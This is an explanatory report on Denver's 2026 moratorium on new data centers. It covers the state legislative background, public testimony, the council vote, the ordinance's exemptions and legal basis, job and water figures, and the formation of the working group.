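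The same month, Valdez circulated a 58-page rewrite of the bill. It would have required data centers to use 75 percent renewable power through 2039 and 100 percent after that, according to *Despite bill death, negotiations on potential data-center incentives continue* in The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site. The House committee Valdez chaired was due to hear an amended version in late April but took it off the calendar, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The rewrite did not win over enough members. On May 7, Valdez asked the committee to postpone the bill indefinitely, and the committee agreed 11 to 2, which killed the bill.

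Kipp had six days left before the session ended. She and her allies spent the weekend adding limited tax incentives to SB26-102. The new version would have offered the incentives to two data centers a year from 2029 through 2034, or 12 in all, and would have ensured that union workers built the centers. It kept the community review requirement and tied the renewable power rules to each utility's progress in cutting emissions. The text went out at about 10 p.m. on Sunday, May 10, for a committee hearing the next afternoon.

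Kipp arrived at the Capitol on Monday believing she had the votes, according to *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?* (Best, 2026). She then saw union representatives lobbying legislators against the bill, and several senators told her they did not want to rewrite such an important measure with three days left. She asked the committee to drop the bill, and it voted 9 to 0 to do so. Senator Kyle Mullica, a sponsor of the rival bill, was among those voting.

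Kipp blamed the unions, which said environmental groups had shut them out of the negotiations. She disputed this, saying she and her supporters had held about a hundred meetings, some with labor. Best's account suggests the opposition was broader. County commissioners texted Republican Senator Byron Pelton that morning that the bill was not ready, and local governments thought it intruded on their power to decide where data centers go. No utilities publicly supported the bill.

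Some people in the electricity sector also objected that hourly matching was physically impossible. That was a fair criticism of a fixed 100 percent requirement, but the original bill had required the PUC to set a lower figure if necessary. A more basic problem was that the unions wanted incentives large enough to bring construction to Colorado, while many voters were writing to legislators to oppose any incentives. Governor Jared Polis favored attracting data centers, but his staff began pushing for a compromise only after Valdez's bill had died, and Kipp thought another week would have been enough.

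Water was one of the few points of agreement. According to Best, all parties accepted that new centers should use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water and needs little topping up. DE3's cooling towers would not fit that description.

### What remained for Denver and the PUC

Kipp promised to return with another bill in 2027. Colorado was left with no incentives for data centers and no environmental rules written specifically for them. The Sum & Substance's *Death of second data-center bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards* (2026) concluded that only local governments would regulate the industry, while The Denver Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers kill both major data center bills* (2026) said that the PUC would now do so. Each is partly right, since local governments regulate where data centers can be built and the PUC regulates Xcel's rates.

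The second bill failed a week before Denver's hearing on the moratorium. The city could still adopt some of the bill's ideas, such as ending approval by right or requiring operators to report their water use. But it would have to do so without the model code that SB26-102 would have required the state to publish by June 2027. Legislative staff had budgeted $400,000 in consultants' fees for that code.

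The city could not impose the protections for other electricity customers itself. The PUC could consider similar terms when it took up Xcel's rates for very large customers later in the year, but Best had heard that the agency was short-staffed, with about 20 vacancies. Colorado law still allowed the discounts that SB26-102 would have banned for large data centers. In 2025, legislators had extended the maximum length of such discounts to 25 years, according to *Data Center Impacts on Public Health and Environment*, a memorandum that Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) wrote for Kipp.

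## May 18, 2026: the public hearing and the vote

The council took up the moratorium on Monday, May 18, a week after the second state bill failed. Workers were renovating the council chambers, so members met in a community room with limited seating, according to The Denver Gazette's *Data centers, Rossonian Hotel on Denver City Council agenda*. Before the meeting, the GES Coalition held a press conference where organizer Alfonso Espino called the pause "an important first step". Close to 60 people signed up to speak, The Gazette reported. Many came from north Denver, and the testimony lasted more than two hours.

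The council then passed the bill unanimously. The council has 13 seats, but news reports of the vote don't include a roll call, so some members may have been absent.

### Residents on health, water and notice

Many of the speakers had spent about a year opposing CoreSite DE3. Shannon Hoffman told council members they would never want their mothers to live next to the building, according to Denver7. The unfinished home for low-income seniors is yards from the generators. The residents' best health argument was that even a modest new source of diesel exhaust mattered more in a neighborhood that already had so much pollution and asthma.

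CoreSite says in its information sheet for residents that data centers have "very minimal" effects on air quality. It argues that they bring less traffic than an ordinary office and fewer fumes than typical businesses in industrial zones. The comparison with other industry is reasonable, because the land was zoned for industry and another owner could have built something dirtier. The comparison with an office is weaker, because few offices have anything like the data center's 14 large outdoor diesel engines. Neither comparison shows how much the added exhaust would affect people who already live near highways and a refinery.

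CoreSite points out that a single peach grower in Palisade uses about 288,000 gallons of water a day, more than DE3 would at full load. But Palisade is on the other side of the Rocky Mountains, and its orchards are not Denver Water customers. The company's more local example is a soft drink bottling plant once proposed near Denver's airport, which would have used 3.4 million gallons a day, about 15 times DE3's maximum. That makes it hard to justify restricting data centers for their water use alone, though the moratorium's sponsors were also worried about electricity, pollution and zoning.

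Residents also complained that the city had approved DE3 without properly notifying them. CoreSite says it followed the city's required planning steps and had to design the site before it could show neighbors the layout. The required steps did not include a public hearing, so the complaint was mostly about the city's procedure, which the council could change.

### The call for a permanent ban

Some speakers wanted the council to go further. Jesus Loaiza told members that "a pause is not enough" and urged them to ban data centers outright. Others accepted the moratorium but wanted it to lead to a permanent ban. Alessandra Chavira, a community activist, told Denver7 that the best outcome would be for CoreSite's building to shut down and become something useful to the neighborhood.

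The case for a ban rests partly on distrust. A moratorium expires, and residents who had seen DE3 approved without a hearing had little reason to expect the rules written during the pause to be strict. A ban would also spare neighborhoods from negotiating with each new developer. Opposition to data centers is common well outside Denver. Wilson (2026), in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*, cites a Gallup poll in which about 70 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their town.

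The strongest testimony concerned conditions in Elyria-Swansea, which do not justify a citywide ban. Data centers in older downtown buildings have caused little public dispute. A citywide ban would treat another server floor downtown the same as a new building with diesel generators beside a clinic. It would also leave Denver residents using online services from data centers elsewhere, and people living near them would bear the pollution.

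The GES Coalition's own demands were narrower than a citywide ban. In a letter for supporters to send to council members, the coalition and its partners asked for a prohibition on new large data centers in "disproportionately impacted communities", including Globeville and Elyria-Swansea. Elsewhere, they wanted the city to end approval by right and require public hearings, according to Action Network's *Ensure the Data Center Moratorium Protects the People*. The letter also asked for:

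- Tier 4 or cleaner backup generators, with public reports of their running time as it happens and automatic shutdown if the emission controls fail
- no tax breaks, discounted electricity or other public subsidies for data centers
- no approvals during the moratorium through phased applications, permit amendments or new utility agreements
- continuing oversight by residents after the city adopts its rules.

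The letter's demand about phased applications would matter most to CoreSite, whose approved site development plan already covered two more buildings.

After the vote, the coalition said the year "must not become a lobbyist waiting room", according to Mile High CRE's *City Council Enacts Moratorium on Data Center Development*. The coalition wanted binding protections before the next approval or expansion. Espino told Denver7 that the real fight would be over what followed the moratorium.

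### "Closed for business"

Daniel Riley made the main business argument against the bill. He is a vice president of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation, which recruits employers to the region. Riley accepted that residents had raised legitimate questions about energy, water and community engagement, and that they were right to want answers. But he called a moratorium on an entire industry the wrong tool and said it set "a troubling precedent" for how Denver deals with business. Other opponents said the pause would lead companies to think Denver was not open for business.

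Riley's point about precedent applied beyond data centers. If the council could stop one lawful industry because the zoning code had fallen behind, companies in other new industries might wonder whether Denver would do the same to them. Councilmember Paul Kashmann, one of the sponsors, defended that precedent when he answered a resident who had raised a similar objection. He said Denver was "definitely no longer open for unregulated businesses" that seriously threatened the community's health and welfare, Government Technology reported. Kashmann said this applied "regardless of the industry".

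Under Riley's approach, the city would have kept accepting applications while it wrote the new rules, which would have avoided sending a bad signal to investors. But the old code would have applied to any application filed in the meantime, and it allowed data centers by right as a kind of warehouse. Developers who expected stricter rules would have had good reason to apply early. The approach would have worked only if the city could write the rules quickly or if no one rushed to apply before they took effect.

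Not all business groups opposed the pause. The Downtown Denver Partnership registered as neutral, and its vice president of external affairs, Britt Diehl, said it was reasonable to study the effects of data centers before writing regulations.

CoreSite did not attack the moratorium in its public statements that day. Spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski told The Gazette that innovation and investment in Denver could coexist with "smart land use and environmental standards". That was closer to the sponsors' position than to Riley's, though it did not commit the company to any particular standard. A spokesperson told Denver7 that the moratorium was about future data centers and "not about CoreSite". That was technically correct, since DE3 could go ahead, but most of the anger at the hearing was about DE3, and any new rules would affect the two buildings CoreSite might add.

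The Data Center Coalition, the industry's national trade group, repeated the argument in August. Dan Diorio, its vice president of state policy, said that moratoriums discourage investment and signal that a place is "closed for business", and that local leaders should instead work with the industry on reasonable rules. But a moratorium sets Denver apart less as more places adopt one. The Gazette reported in May that a national tracker listed 69 active moratoriums, and in October KGTV counted nearly 500 communities with pauses or bans. The two counts may use different definitions, so they do not prove a sevenfold rise in five months, but they suggest that a developer looking for a city without local opposition had fewer choices by the autumn.

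Developers also lose money where there are no clear rules. Research by the energy news site Heatmap, cited by The Gazette, found that at least 25 proposed data centers were dropped after local protests in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. A developer may prefer strict rules to a lenient code if the strict rules reduce the risk that protests will stop a project after the land is bought. According to its community page, CoreSite recently renewed the lease on its downtown headquarters for more than 11 years. The page doesn't date the renewal, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the vote, but the company is clearly not leaving Denver.

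### Testing the jobs argument

Speakers from two construction unions talked about jobs. Sergio Cordova of Denver Pipefitters Local 208 told the council that data centers provide work long after the initial construction, through maintenance, equipment upgrades, retrofits and expansions. He said they also sustain apprenticeships for young workers. Julian Aguilar of IBEW Local 68, an electricians' union, said "this data center" could provide at least ten years of wages and benefits for his members. If he meant DE3, the moratorium did not threaten that work.

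CoreSite says in its fact sheet that it hired about 175 construction workers for DE3 over 24 months and as many as 250 at the peak. The 175 is presumably an average, since a total could not be smaller than the peak. According to 9News, the city forecast the same number of daily construction jobs for the whole campus in 2024, so CoreSite may have repeated the forecast rather than counted its workers.

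If an average of 175 people worked on DE3 for two years, that came to 350 worker-years of employment. The roughly 20 long-term employees CoreSite plans to hire would need more than 17 years to match that, so most of the employment comes at the beginning.

Other projects follow the same pattern. In Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, the legislative auditor, JLARC, obtained typical staffing figures from industry representatives. Eagle Mountain City published a forecast for a QTS campus in Utah. *Data center plans to invest $254 million and generate $76 million* (2024), from the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development, covers a smaller project by the developer Vantage.

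| Project | Size | Construction workers | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreSite DE3 | 170,000 sq ft | about 175 on average, 250 at peak | about 20 |
| CoreSite's full campus (2024 forecast) | 600,000 sq ft | 175 on average | up to 75 |
| Typical Virginia data center | 250,000 sq ft | about 1,500 at peak | about 50, half of them contractors |
| QTS campus, Utah (forecast) | five buildings | more than 2,000 in total | more than 100 |
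| Vantage, Nevada (forecast) | $254 million investment | no figure | about 10 within five years |

CoreSite's figure of 20 permanent employees looks realistic. QTS expects about the same number for each of its buildings. A Virginia data center scaled down to DE3's size would have about 34 workers, 17 of them contractors. CoreSite's figure probably leaves out contractors, who would do some of the maintenance work Cordova described. He was right that a count of permanent employees misses part of the work, but based on the Virginia figures, there would be only about as many contractors as permanent employees.

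The construction figures vary much more. DE3's peak was a sixth of the Virginia figure, although the building is about two-thirds the size. Estimates from Virginia could therefore greatly exaggerate what Denver would gain from a similar building. CoreSite also says that each data center job supports more than six others, a ratio from a national study by the accounting firm PwC that covers the whole U.S. economy. At that ratio, DE3's 20 employees would support about 120 other jobs, many of them outside Denver.

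A brief from George Mason University (2026) calls employment the "most misused data-center statistic" because supporters cite the large number of construction jobs and opponents cite the small number of permanent ones. Building a data center in Virginia usually takes 12 to 18 months, after which the workers need another project. Virginia builds so many data centers that the work employs roughly 59,000 construction workers at a time. Denver had no comparable series of projects for the moratorium to interrupt, and its existing data centers would still need maintenance. The unions were therefore likely to lose few jobs in the first year of the pause. They had more to lose from the permanent rules, which could determine whether Denver ever had a steady series of data center projects.

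Tax revenue is a better economic argument for data centers than jobs. CoreSite, citing estimates by the city's economic development office, says DE3 will generate $5.5 million a year in property taxes, or about $275,000 for each permanent employee. The money would matter to a city with a large budget gap. A finance report on the May 18 agenda warned that general fund revenue could fall about 2 percent below forecast if the economy weakened.

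### Why the council voted yes

Council members supported the bill for different reasons. Kevin Flynn argued that the zoning code had not kept up with the technology. He said Denver had had data centers for decades, but their resource needs had grown at an "almost superhuman pace", and it was hard to picture society or technology ten years ahead. Such rapid change was a good reason to stop using the warehouse category for data centers, but it also implied that any new rules could soon be out of date, especially if they described particular equipment. The city said that 71 percent of Colorado cities, like Denver, had no rules specific to data centers.

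Diana Romero Campbell said she was grateful that Denver was not waiting for the state to decide what happened in the city. Both state bills had failed, so waiting would have meant at least another year without new rules. Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, another sponsor, said the moratorium would give the city time to write "equitable regulations" that protected water, energy and neighbors. Sarah Parady went further, saying after she heard about the health effects, "I just don't see how we can even consider allowing this."

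Several members said they regretted letting CoreSite build in Elyria-Swansea. Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to the residents of Globeville and Elyria-Swansea. "I'm sorry that I did not stop that data center," she said, referring to 2024, when CoreSite sought a $9 million tax incentive. She called it a "misstep in thinking" about what the mayor's administration had brought to the council.

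Sandoval's regret had some basis, although the incentive was separate from permission to build. The council discussed the project in October 2024, about five months before city staff approved the site development plan in March 2025. Members could have proposed a moratorium or a zoning code change during that time but did not, and it is uncertain whether either would have applied to a project already under review. By May 2026, the council could apologize for DE3 but could act only on later projects.

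Flor Alvidrez objected to the plan for a working group, saying she had seen the administration set up task forces "over and over again" and none had worked out. She voted yes anyway because she thought the least the council could do was keep more data centers from being built in the meantime. Events have partly supported her doubts, since the council had planned to convene the group within weeks but the city did not name its members until October, almost halfway through the moratorium. By August, the mayor's office and the sponsors had agreed to extend the moratorium if necessary, according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*.

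Members who disagreed about the remedy could all vote for the bill because it did not commit them to one. Parady could support it as a first step toward keeping data centers out, and Flynn as time to repair the zoning code. Alvidrez got an immediate stop even if the working group achieved nothing. Rejecting the bill would have kept a system that let staff approve a data center as if it were a warehouse, and no member is reported to have defended that system. Passing it had few drawbacks by comparison, since DE3 could continue and no other developer was known to be waiting. The council would still have to vote on any changes to the zoning code, and each member could oppose them.

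## What the ordinance stops and what it exempts

The ordinance stops city staff from handling certain applications, but only when a data center is the proposed primary use (the main purpose of the property). This is narrower than a ban on building data centers. Most public information about the ordinance's terms comes from summaries in council agendas and news reports rather than its full text.

### The applications that Denver stopped taking

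*Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026), on the industry website Baxtel, has the fullest list of what the ordinance stops. According to that list, the city may not accept, process or approve zoning permits, site development plans or amendment applications for data centers. Amendments change plans the city has already approved, so if the moratorium did not cover them, a developer with an approved warehouse could ask to turn it into a data center. The GES Coalition had asked the council to prevent such approvals.

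The ban on accepting applications matters because of Colorado's statute on vested property rights, which protect a developer from rules adopted after a project reaches a certain stage of approval. Under the statute, a local government generally has to judge a development plan by the rules in force when the developer applied, except when there is an urgent threat to public health and safety. If Denver had kept taking applications, developers could have filed early to avoid new rules. The ban on processing would also freeze any application already under review on May 21.

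The missing zoning category was only one reason for the pause. *Colorado Moratoria* lists concerns about water, energy, noise, air quality, siting, vulnerable communities and the risk that other customers would pay for data centers' electricity. The ordinance requires the working group to address water consumption, noise, air quality and placement, according to Cole's *Colorado killed its only data center water bills*. The ordinance itself sets no limits on any of these, so DE3 can open under the existing rules.

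### Primary use and the telecommunications exemption

The published summaries do not give the ordinance's definition of a data center, but they agree on the primary-use test, which distinguishes buildings used mainly to house servers from those that merely contain some. The test is harder to apply to a building with several uses, and 41 of the 46 data centers the city counted in March share their buildings. Servers might fill a third of a building's floors but use most of its electricity, so staff could reach different answers depending on whether they measured floor area or power.

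Oladimeji reports that the moratorium also excludes facilities "primarily focused on communications or telecommunications". The reports don't explain why, but one likely reason is that federal law bars cities from effectively prohibiting telecommunications services, so a pause that stopped a phone company from housing its switching equipment could have led to a lawsuit.

The exemption could be difficult to apply in central Denver. CoreSite describes the Denver Gas and Electric Building as the most interconnected building in the Rocky Mountain region. Network companies rent space in such buildings to connect with one another, and other customers rent space for ordinary servers. The owner of a similar new project could argue that the project's main purpose was telecommunications, and city staff would have to decide how much of the space had to serve that purpose.

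### When the pause ends

The moratorium began on May 21, 2026, three days after the vote, and is due to end on May 21, 2027. City officials said it would end sooner if Denver adopted rules written for data centers, according to Bhakta (2026), in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*. The final ordinance therefore seems to keep the alternative end date from the April draft.

The one-year limit applies whether or not the rules are ready. If the council has neither adopted rules nor extended the pause by May 21, 2027, the city will presumably have to resume accepting applications under the old warehouse category.

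### The city's legal authority

Denver is a home-rule city, meaning the Colorado constitution lets it govern local matters under its own charter. Its ordinances override conflicting state laws on purely local matters, but state law prevails where the state also has a substantial interest. Zoning is largely a local matter, so the council did not need the legislature's permission to pause new data centers.

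Home rule has not protected every local moratorium. In 2016, the Colorado Supreme Court struck down a five-year moratorium on hydraulic fracturing in Fort Collins, another home-rule city, because it conflicted with the state's oil and gas law. Denver's pause is much less vulnerable to a similar challenge because Colorado has no comparable state law on data centers.

A landowner could instead argue that the pause takes property without compensation. In a 2002 case about land near Lake Tahoe, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on development was not automatically a taking. The court added that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve special skepticism. Denver's one-year limit helps the city, though a long extension would weaken its position.

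### Four cases

| Project | Effect of the moratorium | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CoreSite DE3 | Construction can continue | Reported exemption |
| CoreSite's two later buildings, DE4 and DE5 | No new permits during the pause | News reports, supported by the exemption's wording |
| Server room inside a hospital | None | Inference from the primary-use test |
| Expansion of a downtown data center | Depends on the work and on how staff apply the test | Inference |

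City leaders told Denver7 that the moratorium did not apply to DE3 because of how far construction had progressed and the approvals the developer already had.

A hospital's server room should be unaffected because the property's main purpose is treating patients. The same reasoning covers a university's computer room or a bank's servers in its own office tower. If the hospital built a separate building on its campus just for servers, city staff would have to decide whether it counts as part of the hospital or as a data center.

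Whether the moratorium affects an existing downtown data center depends on the work planned. CoreSite's two downtown data centers have only 35,000 square feet between them, according to Data Center Dynamics. Replacing old servers in that space should not require any of the paused approvals. Converting another office floor into server space might require a zoning permit. The moratorium would probably block the permit if staff looked only at that floor, but might not if they looked at the whole building and found that offices were still its main use. The city would probably have to refuse an application to add a wing to a building that is already entirely a data center, because the building's main use would be less open to dispute.

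Government Technology reported that existing data centers in Denver were unaffected and that future rules could apply to expansions, which leaves unclear how the pause treats an expansion proposed while it is in effect. Denver could have avoided this uncertainty by mentioning expansions explicitly, as Cleveland did. City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026) describes a three-month pause that, like Denver's, applies only where a data center is the principal use, but that expressly covers the expansion of existing centers.

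### CoreSite's next two buildings

Reports disagree about whether the moratorium stops DE4 and DE5. Denver7 reported that later phases of the project would "come to a halt during the moratorium", and Bhakta wrote that the measure blocks both buildings. But in March, city planning spokesperson Alex Foster told Axios that the moratorium would not stop future phases and that they would have to follow any new regulations. The Gazette also said after the vote that the two buildings would be subject to new rules.

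These accounts mostly describe different periods. CoreSite cannot get new permits for the two buildings during the moratorium. Afterward it can apply again, and the city expects to review the applications under whatever rules it has adopted. Foster was speaking before the council had a bill to vote on, and probably meant that the moratorium would not stop the buildings permanently.

The reported exemption is for projects with permits, and the city has issued permits only for DE3. CoreSite could argue that DE4 and DE5 are also exempt because the site development plan that city staff approved in March 2025 covers all three buildings. But an approved plan only settles matters such as the layout of the site, and a developer still needs permits before it can build.

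It is doubtful that the same plan also gives CoreSite a vested right to build under the old rules after the pause. The state statute protects a plan that a local government approved after public notice and a hearing, and Denver's staff approved CoreSite's plan without a hearing. That procedure, which angered residents, may therefore have left the company's later buildings without this protection. The statute also normally limits the right to three years. If CoreSite did acquire the right in March 2025, it would expire in March 2028, and the company does not expect to need DE4 or DE5 before 2030.

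CoreSite also said in 2023 that it had "conceptual approval" for a three-building campus. That approval was an early step in the city's review and almost certainly came too early to create a vested right.

The separate council bill to keep site development plans valid for longer might save CoreSite from repeating the site review. CoreSite would still need the missing permits, and a plan can remain valid under city rules without giving its owner a vested right under state law.

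The pause is therefore unlikely to delay CoreSite. The rules that follow it could affect the company much more, because they may determine whether it can build on the rest of its land and what equipment it must install.

### Whether DE3 will have to meet the new rules

Councilmember Darrell Watson, whose district includes DE3, told Denver7 in August that the building "will be held accountable for any of those new regulations as well". The mayor's office was more cautious in February, saying that existing and permitted projects "may be expected to follow new guidelines", The Center Square reported.

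CoreSite has a strong vested right to finish DE3 and use it as a data center. Colorado courts protect an owner who has relied on a valid building permit and spent substantial sums on construction, and by August the building was nearly complete. But this protection doesn't exempt the owner from every later law. How far Watson is right depends on what the new rules require.

If Denver required data centers to be several hundred feet from homes, DE3 would probably become a nonconforming use, one that was lawful when it began but that the current rules would not allow. Cities normally let such uses continue, though they often restrict expansion. Forcing DE3 to close would invite a claim for compensation, even if the city gave CoreSite several years to close it.

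Denver has more freedom to regulate how existing data centers operate. It could set a noise limit, restrict the hours for testing generators or require regular reports on water use. The city's Energize Denver program already sets energy targets for large buildings, regardless of their age. CoreSite would have a weak case for ignoring similar rules, provided they were reasonable and did not conflict with state law.

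A requirement to replace DE3's 14 diesel generators or its cooling towers would be the hardest to enforce. CoreSite could argue that the city was undoing approvals the company had relied on, and that the state had already permitted the generators. Denver could reply that it was protecting public health. Even a project with a vested right under the state statute must obey general regulations such as building and fire codes, but a rule written only for data centers fits that exception less easily. The city would have a better chance if it applied the requirement when CoreSite replaced old equipment or sought a permit for major changes.

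Watson's statement is therefore too broad. He is probably right about noise, reporting and other operating rules, but not about location. Even the operating rules would apply to DE3 only if the council wrote them to cover existing buildings.

Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition told Denver7 that the working group could start with recommendations to "confront this data center" instead of dealing only with future ones. Under current law, residents can more realistically seek limits on noise and generator testing than the building's closure.

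### Size limits in Seattle and Savannah

Reports on Denver's ordinance mention no minimum size. If the ordinance sets none, the moratorium stops small data centers as well as hyperscale campuses, as long as the data center is the primary use.

Seattle's moratorium uses a similar test, defining data centers as facilities used primarily for storing and processing digital data. It covers expansions as well as new centers, according to the legislative record (Seattle City Council, 2026). The City Council passed it 9 to 0 on June 9. Seattle also attached a work plan for the moratorium period, while Denver's ordinance relies on a working group to recommend the rules.

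In Savannah, Georgia, the city's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026), an agenda item for August 27, proposed a pause on data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 MW or more. It would also prohibit owners from converting warehouses and industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet into data centers.

In Denver, a 10 MW limit would still have covered a project like the 18 MW DE3. At DE3's ratio of power to data center space, 10 MW supports about 54,000 square feet of server rooms. A new center the size of CoreSite's two downtown sites combined would need about 6.5 MW at that ratio, so it could go ahead. Savannah's conversion limit would have had little effect in Denver, where the largest building used entirely as a data center is 188,000 square feet.

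A size limit would have let Denver concentrate on the projects most likely to strain the grid and need many generators. But it would have given developers a reason to propose a 9.9 MW building, or several small ones next to each other. The failed state bill SB26-102 addressed this by counting groups of data centers together. Denver's approach avoids that form of evasion, but a company could still install a large amount of computing equipment in a building with another main purpose and remain outside the moratorium.

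Leaving out a size limit probably does little harm during a one-year pause, since the city knew of no developers waiting to apply. It could do more harm in permanent rules, because a small site serving nearby users might have to pay for the same studies and equipment as a building ten times its size. The City of Savannah also included "objective standards and criteria for exceptions" in its draft. Reports of Denver's ordinance mention no similar way to seek an exception, so the developer of a small data center would probably have to wait for the pause to end or persuade the council to amend the ordinance.

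## June to December 2026: how the working group was formed

The moratorium stopped applications but did not set any rules for data centers. The council left the first stage of setting rules to a working group, which would assess the effects of data centers and recommend policies in line with existing city plans, The Gazette reported. The city named the members almost five months after the vote. Under the current schedule, the council will not consider new rules until after the moratorium expires.

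### The design presented in May

On the day of the vote, the sponsors presented a plan for a 26-person working group. Government Technology reported how many seats each category of member would have. In August, when the city began looking for members, Denver7 described a similar group with a wider range of experts.

| Members | May design | August description |
|---|---|---|
| Community members | 7 | at least 7 |
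| City department staff | 7 (ex officio) | not mentioned |
| Council members | 3 | not mentioned |
| Advocacy groups | 3 | nonprofits and neighborhood groups |
| Utilities | 2 | included |
| Unions | 2 | included |
| Data center industry | 1 | included |
| Subject experts | 1 | academia, health care and air quality |
| Total | 26 | at least 20 |

"Ex officio" means that the seven staff members would belong to the group because of their jobs. Ex officio members of a committee may have a vote, though people often take the term to mean nonvoting. Neither description covers whether these seven would have one.

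The city staff's status could matter if the group votes on its recommendations. Without staff, the May design has 19 members, so the seven community members and three advocates would have a majority of one. If staff vote too, those ten and the three council members together would be one short of a majority. Community members may not vote as a bloc, however, and the facilitators may prefer to seek consensus, which could give the one industry representative more influence than a single vote would.

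In its letter on Action Network, the GES Coalition had asked for strong representation of neighborhoods like Elyria-Swansea. The city required the group's community members to live in Denver, but neither description of the group reserves a seat for someone from GES.

The same letter warned against "vague recommendations shaped by corporations and lobbyists". With one of 26 seats, the industry could not outvote the other members. Even with the support of both union representatives and both utilities, it would have only five votes. The utilities might not agree with it or with each other, because an electric utility earns money by serving large new customers, while a water utility in a dry region has to worry about finding enough water.

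Industry could have more influence through the information it provides. Few residents can check a claim about cooling or backup power, and the May design gave them only one subject expert. CoreSite told Denver7 after the vote that it looked forward to observing the group and supporting it with "accurate information about data centers". The company knows its own buildings better than anyone else, but it has a stake in the rules, which will apply to the two it has yet to build. The additional experts in the August description would help the group check what companies tell it.

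### Three months before the call for members

In May, the sponsors were still hiring a facilitator. City leaders announced the search for working group members on August 18, almost three months after the moratorium began, and launched a website about the process. Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition told Denver7 it was "really shameful" that setting up the group had taken so long. Mayor Mike Johnston said it was worth taking the time to do the work properly rather than rushing into a solution that residents opposed.

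The city chose Group14 Engineering and Civic Consulting Collaborative to run the group and the public engagement around it, according to Mile High CRE. Group14 is an energy consultancy that specializes in buildings, and Civic Consulting Collaborative works on planning and public participation. Denver is putting $400,000 from its Climate Protection Fund toward the process. The fund's money comes from a sales tax that voters approved in 2020.

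The money is for facilitation, so city planners and lawyers will presumably have to draft most of the new rules themselves.

Applications were open from August 21 to September 4. Two weeks is a short time to recruit volunteers for months of meetings, so the short window probably favored people who were already following the dispute.

Officials had also begun to describe the group's assignment more broadly. The May slides listed zoning, energy use, cooling systems and renewable energy as topics. Govly's *Your Weekly Denver City Council Wrap-Up* (2026), a summary of a city update, says the group would help develop policies, zoning rules and building codes to conserve resources and protect vulnerable communities. But Councilmember Paul Kashmann said the group would evaluate "if and how we might welcome new data centers", and Johnston wanted it to consider whether residents wanted them and, if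 so, how many and where.

The group will find it harder to agree on whether Denver should have more data centers than on how to regulate them. A union representative and a neighborhood advocate might accept the same noise limit, but they are unlikely to agree on a ban. The group could therefore produce detailed recommendations on equipment and leave the council to decide whether to allow more data centers.

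### The 26 members named in October

On October 7, about three weeks before the city's deadline, the mayor and council announced a group of 26 "citizens and experts", Booth and Lenz reported. The May design also had 26 seats, but they may have been divided differently. If the city added experts in health care and air quality without enlarging the group, other categories must have lost seats. Alternatively, the 26 may not include all the city staff.

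The members' names have received little press coverage, so it is unclear who represents Globeville and Elyria-Swansea. Xcel and Denver Water are the most natural candidates for the two utility seats. The industry seat could belong to CoreSite, a competitor or a trade group. CoreSite said in May that it would observe the group's work, which suggests that it did not expect a seat.

The city had planned meetings and small neighborhood gatherings for the rest of 2026 and into 2027. By early December, when less than six months of the moratorium remained, news outlets had apparently not reported any meeting of the working group.

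### Espino's criticism of the selection

The GES Coalition had given the city a list of people it wanted in the group. According to Espino, the list included environmental and community advocates, and academics who understood data centers and utility infrastructure. He told Denver7 in August that officials kept changing their minds about whether to choose members directly or draw them from a pool of applicants. Espino thought the difference hardly mattered, because the mayor's office, council members and "a couple of other folks" would select the members either way. He called the result "a very politicized working group".

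Councilmember Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, one of the moratorium's sponsors, had described the public call for members as a step toward "equitable opportunity for community participation". The call answers only part of Espino's complaint, because it lets more people apply but the same officials still choose the members.

Denver could have let neighborhood organizations choose their own representatives, or filled the community seats by lottery. But a lottery might have left GES without a seat, and the coalition had also hand-picked the people on its list. Johnston and Kashmann disagreed about whether Denver should have more data centers, so if they chose the members jointly, neither could easily have filled the group with allies.

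Espino also said the process felt like "a dog and pony show". He suspected the city wanted to reduce public pressure, leave CoreSite DE3 alone and collect recommendations that officials "don't have to take".

He is right that the group lacks power. Only the council can change the zoning code, and it cannot hand that authority to an appointed panel. So CoreSite was wrong when it said in May that the working group would establish any regulations.

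Councilmember Darrell Watson gave the most direct assurance, saying the group would "drive" the process and that community priorities would shape the regulations. But neither he nor Johnston publicly promised that the city would adopt the group's recommendations, or that it would explain any it rejected. If the city committed to answering each recommendation in writing, the council would keep its authority and officials would find it harder to ignore the group quietly.

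Under the May design, three of the working group's members also sit on the council. With all 13 council members present, an ordinance needs seven votes to pass, so those three would need four colleagues to join them. Mayor Johnston can veto an ordinance, and the council needs nine votes to override him. A proposal that both he and the sponsors support would therefore have a good chance of passing. Espino's concern is more serious for a recommendation that Johnston opposes. Some council members, including Flor Alvidrez, also had their own doubts about task forces.

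### The gap between the moratorium and the new rules

The working group is due to meet through the spring of 2027 and make its recommendations by May. The moratorium expires on May 21. According to Axios, the council will take up a package of policies in the summer.

Under this schedule, Denver would have neither a moratorium nor new rules for a period. To avoid that by adopting rules early, the council would have to move much faster than it plans to. Even if the group finished on May 1, the city would have only 20 days to write the recommendations into law. The moratorium bill, a much simpler measure, took 48 days from committee to a final vote, according to the dates in *Colorado Moratoria*. Changes to the zoning code also need a hearing before the city's planning board.

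Johnston has allowed for a longer wait. When Denver7 asked in August whether rules could be in place before 2028, he said it was "very possible". If the council adopted them at the end of 2027, the gap would last more than seven months.

During that gap, the old warehouse category would presumably apply again, and a plan filed in June could be exempt from standards adopted in August. Even a short gap might give developers enough time to file, because they have known the expiration date since May 2026 and could prepare their applications in advance.

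CoreSite has little commercial reason to hurry, but it could apply during the gap to try to keep its next two buildings under the old rules. That would be worthwhile only if the approval stayed valid until the company needed the buildings.

### How the council could extend the pause

Johnston's office and the sponsors agreed in August to extend the deadline if necessary, but did not say what would make an extension necessary. Under the published schedule, an extension is already necessary unless the council speeds up its work or accepts a gap.

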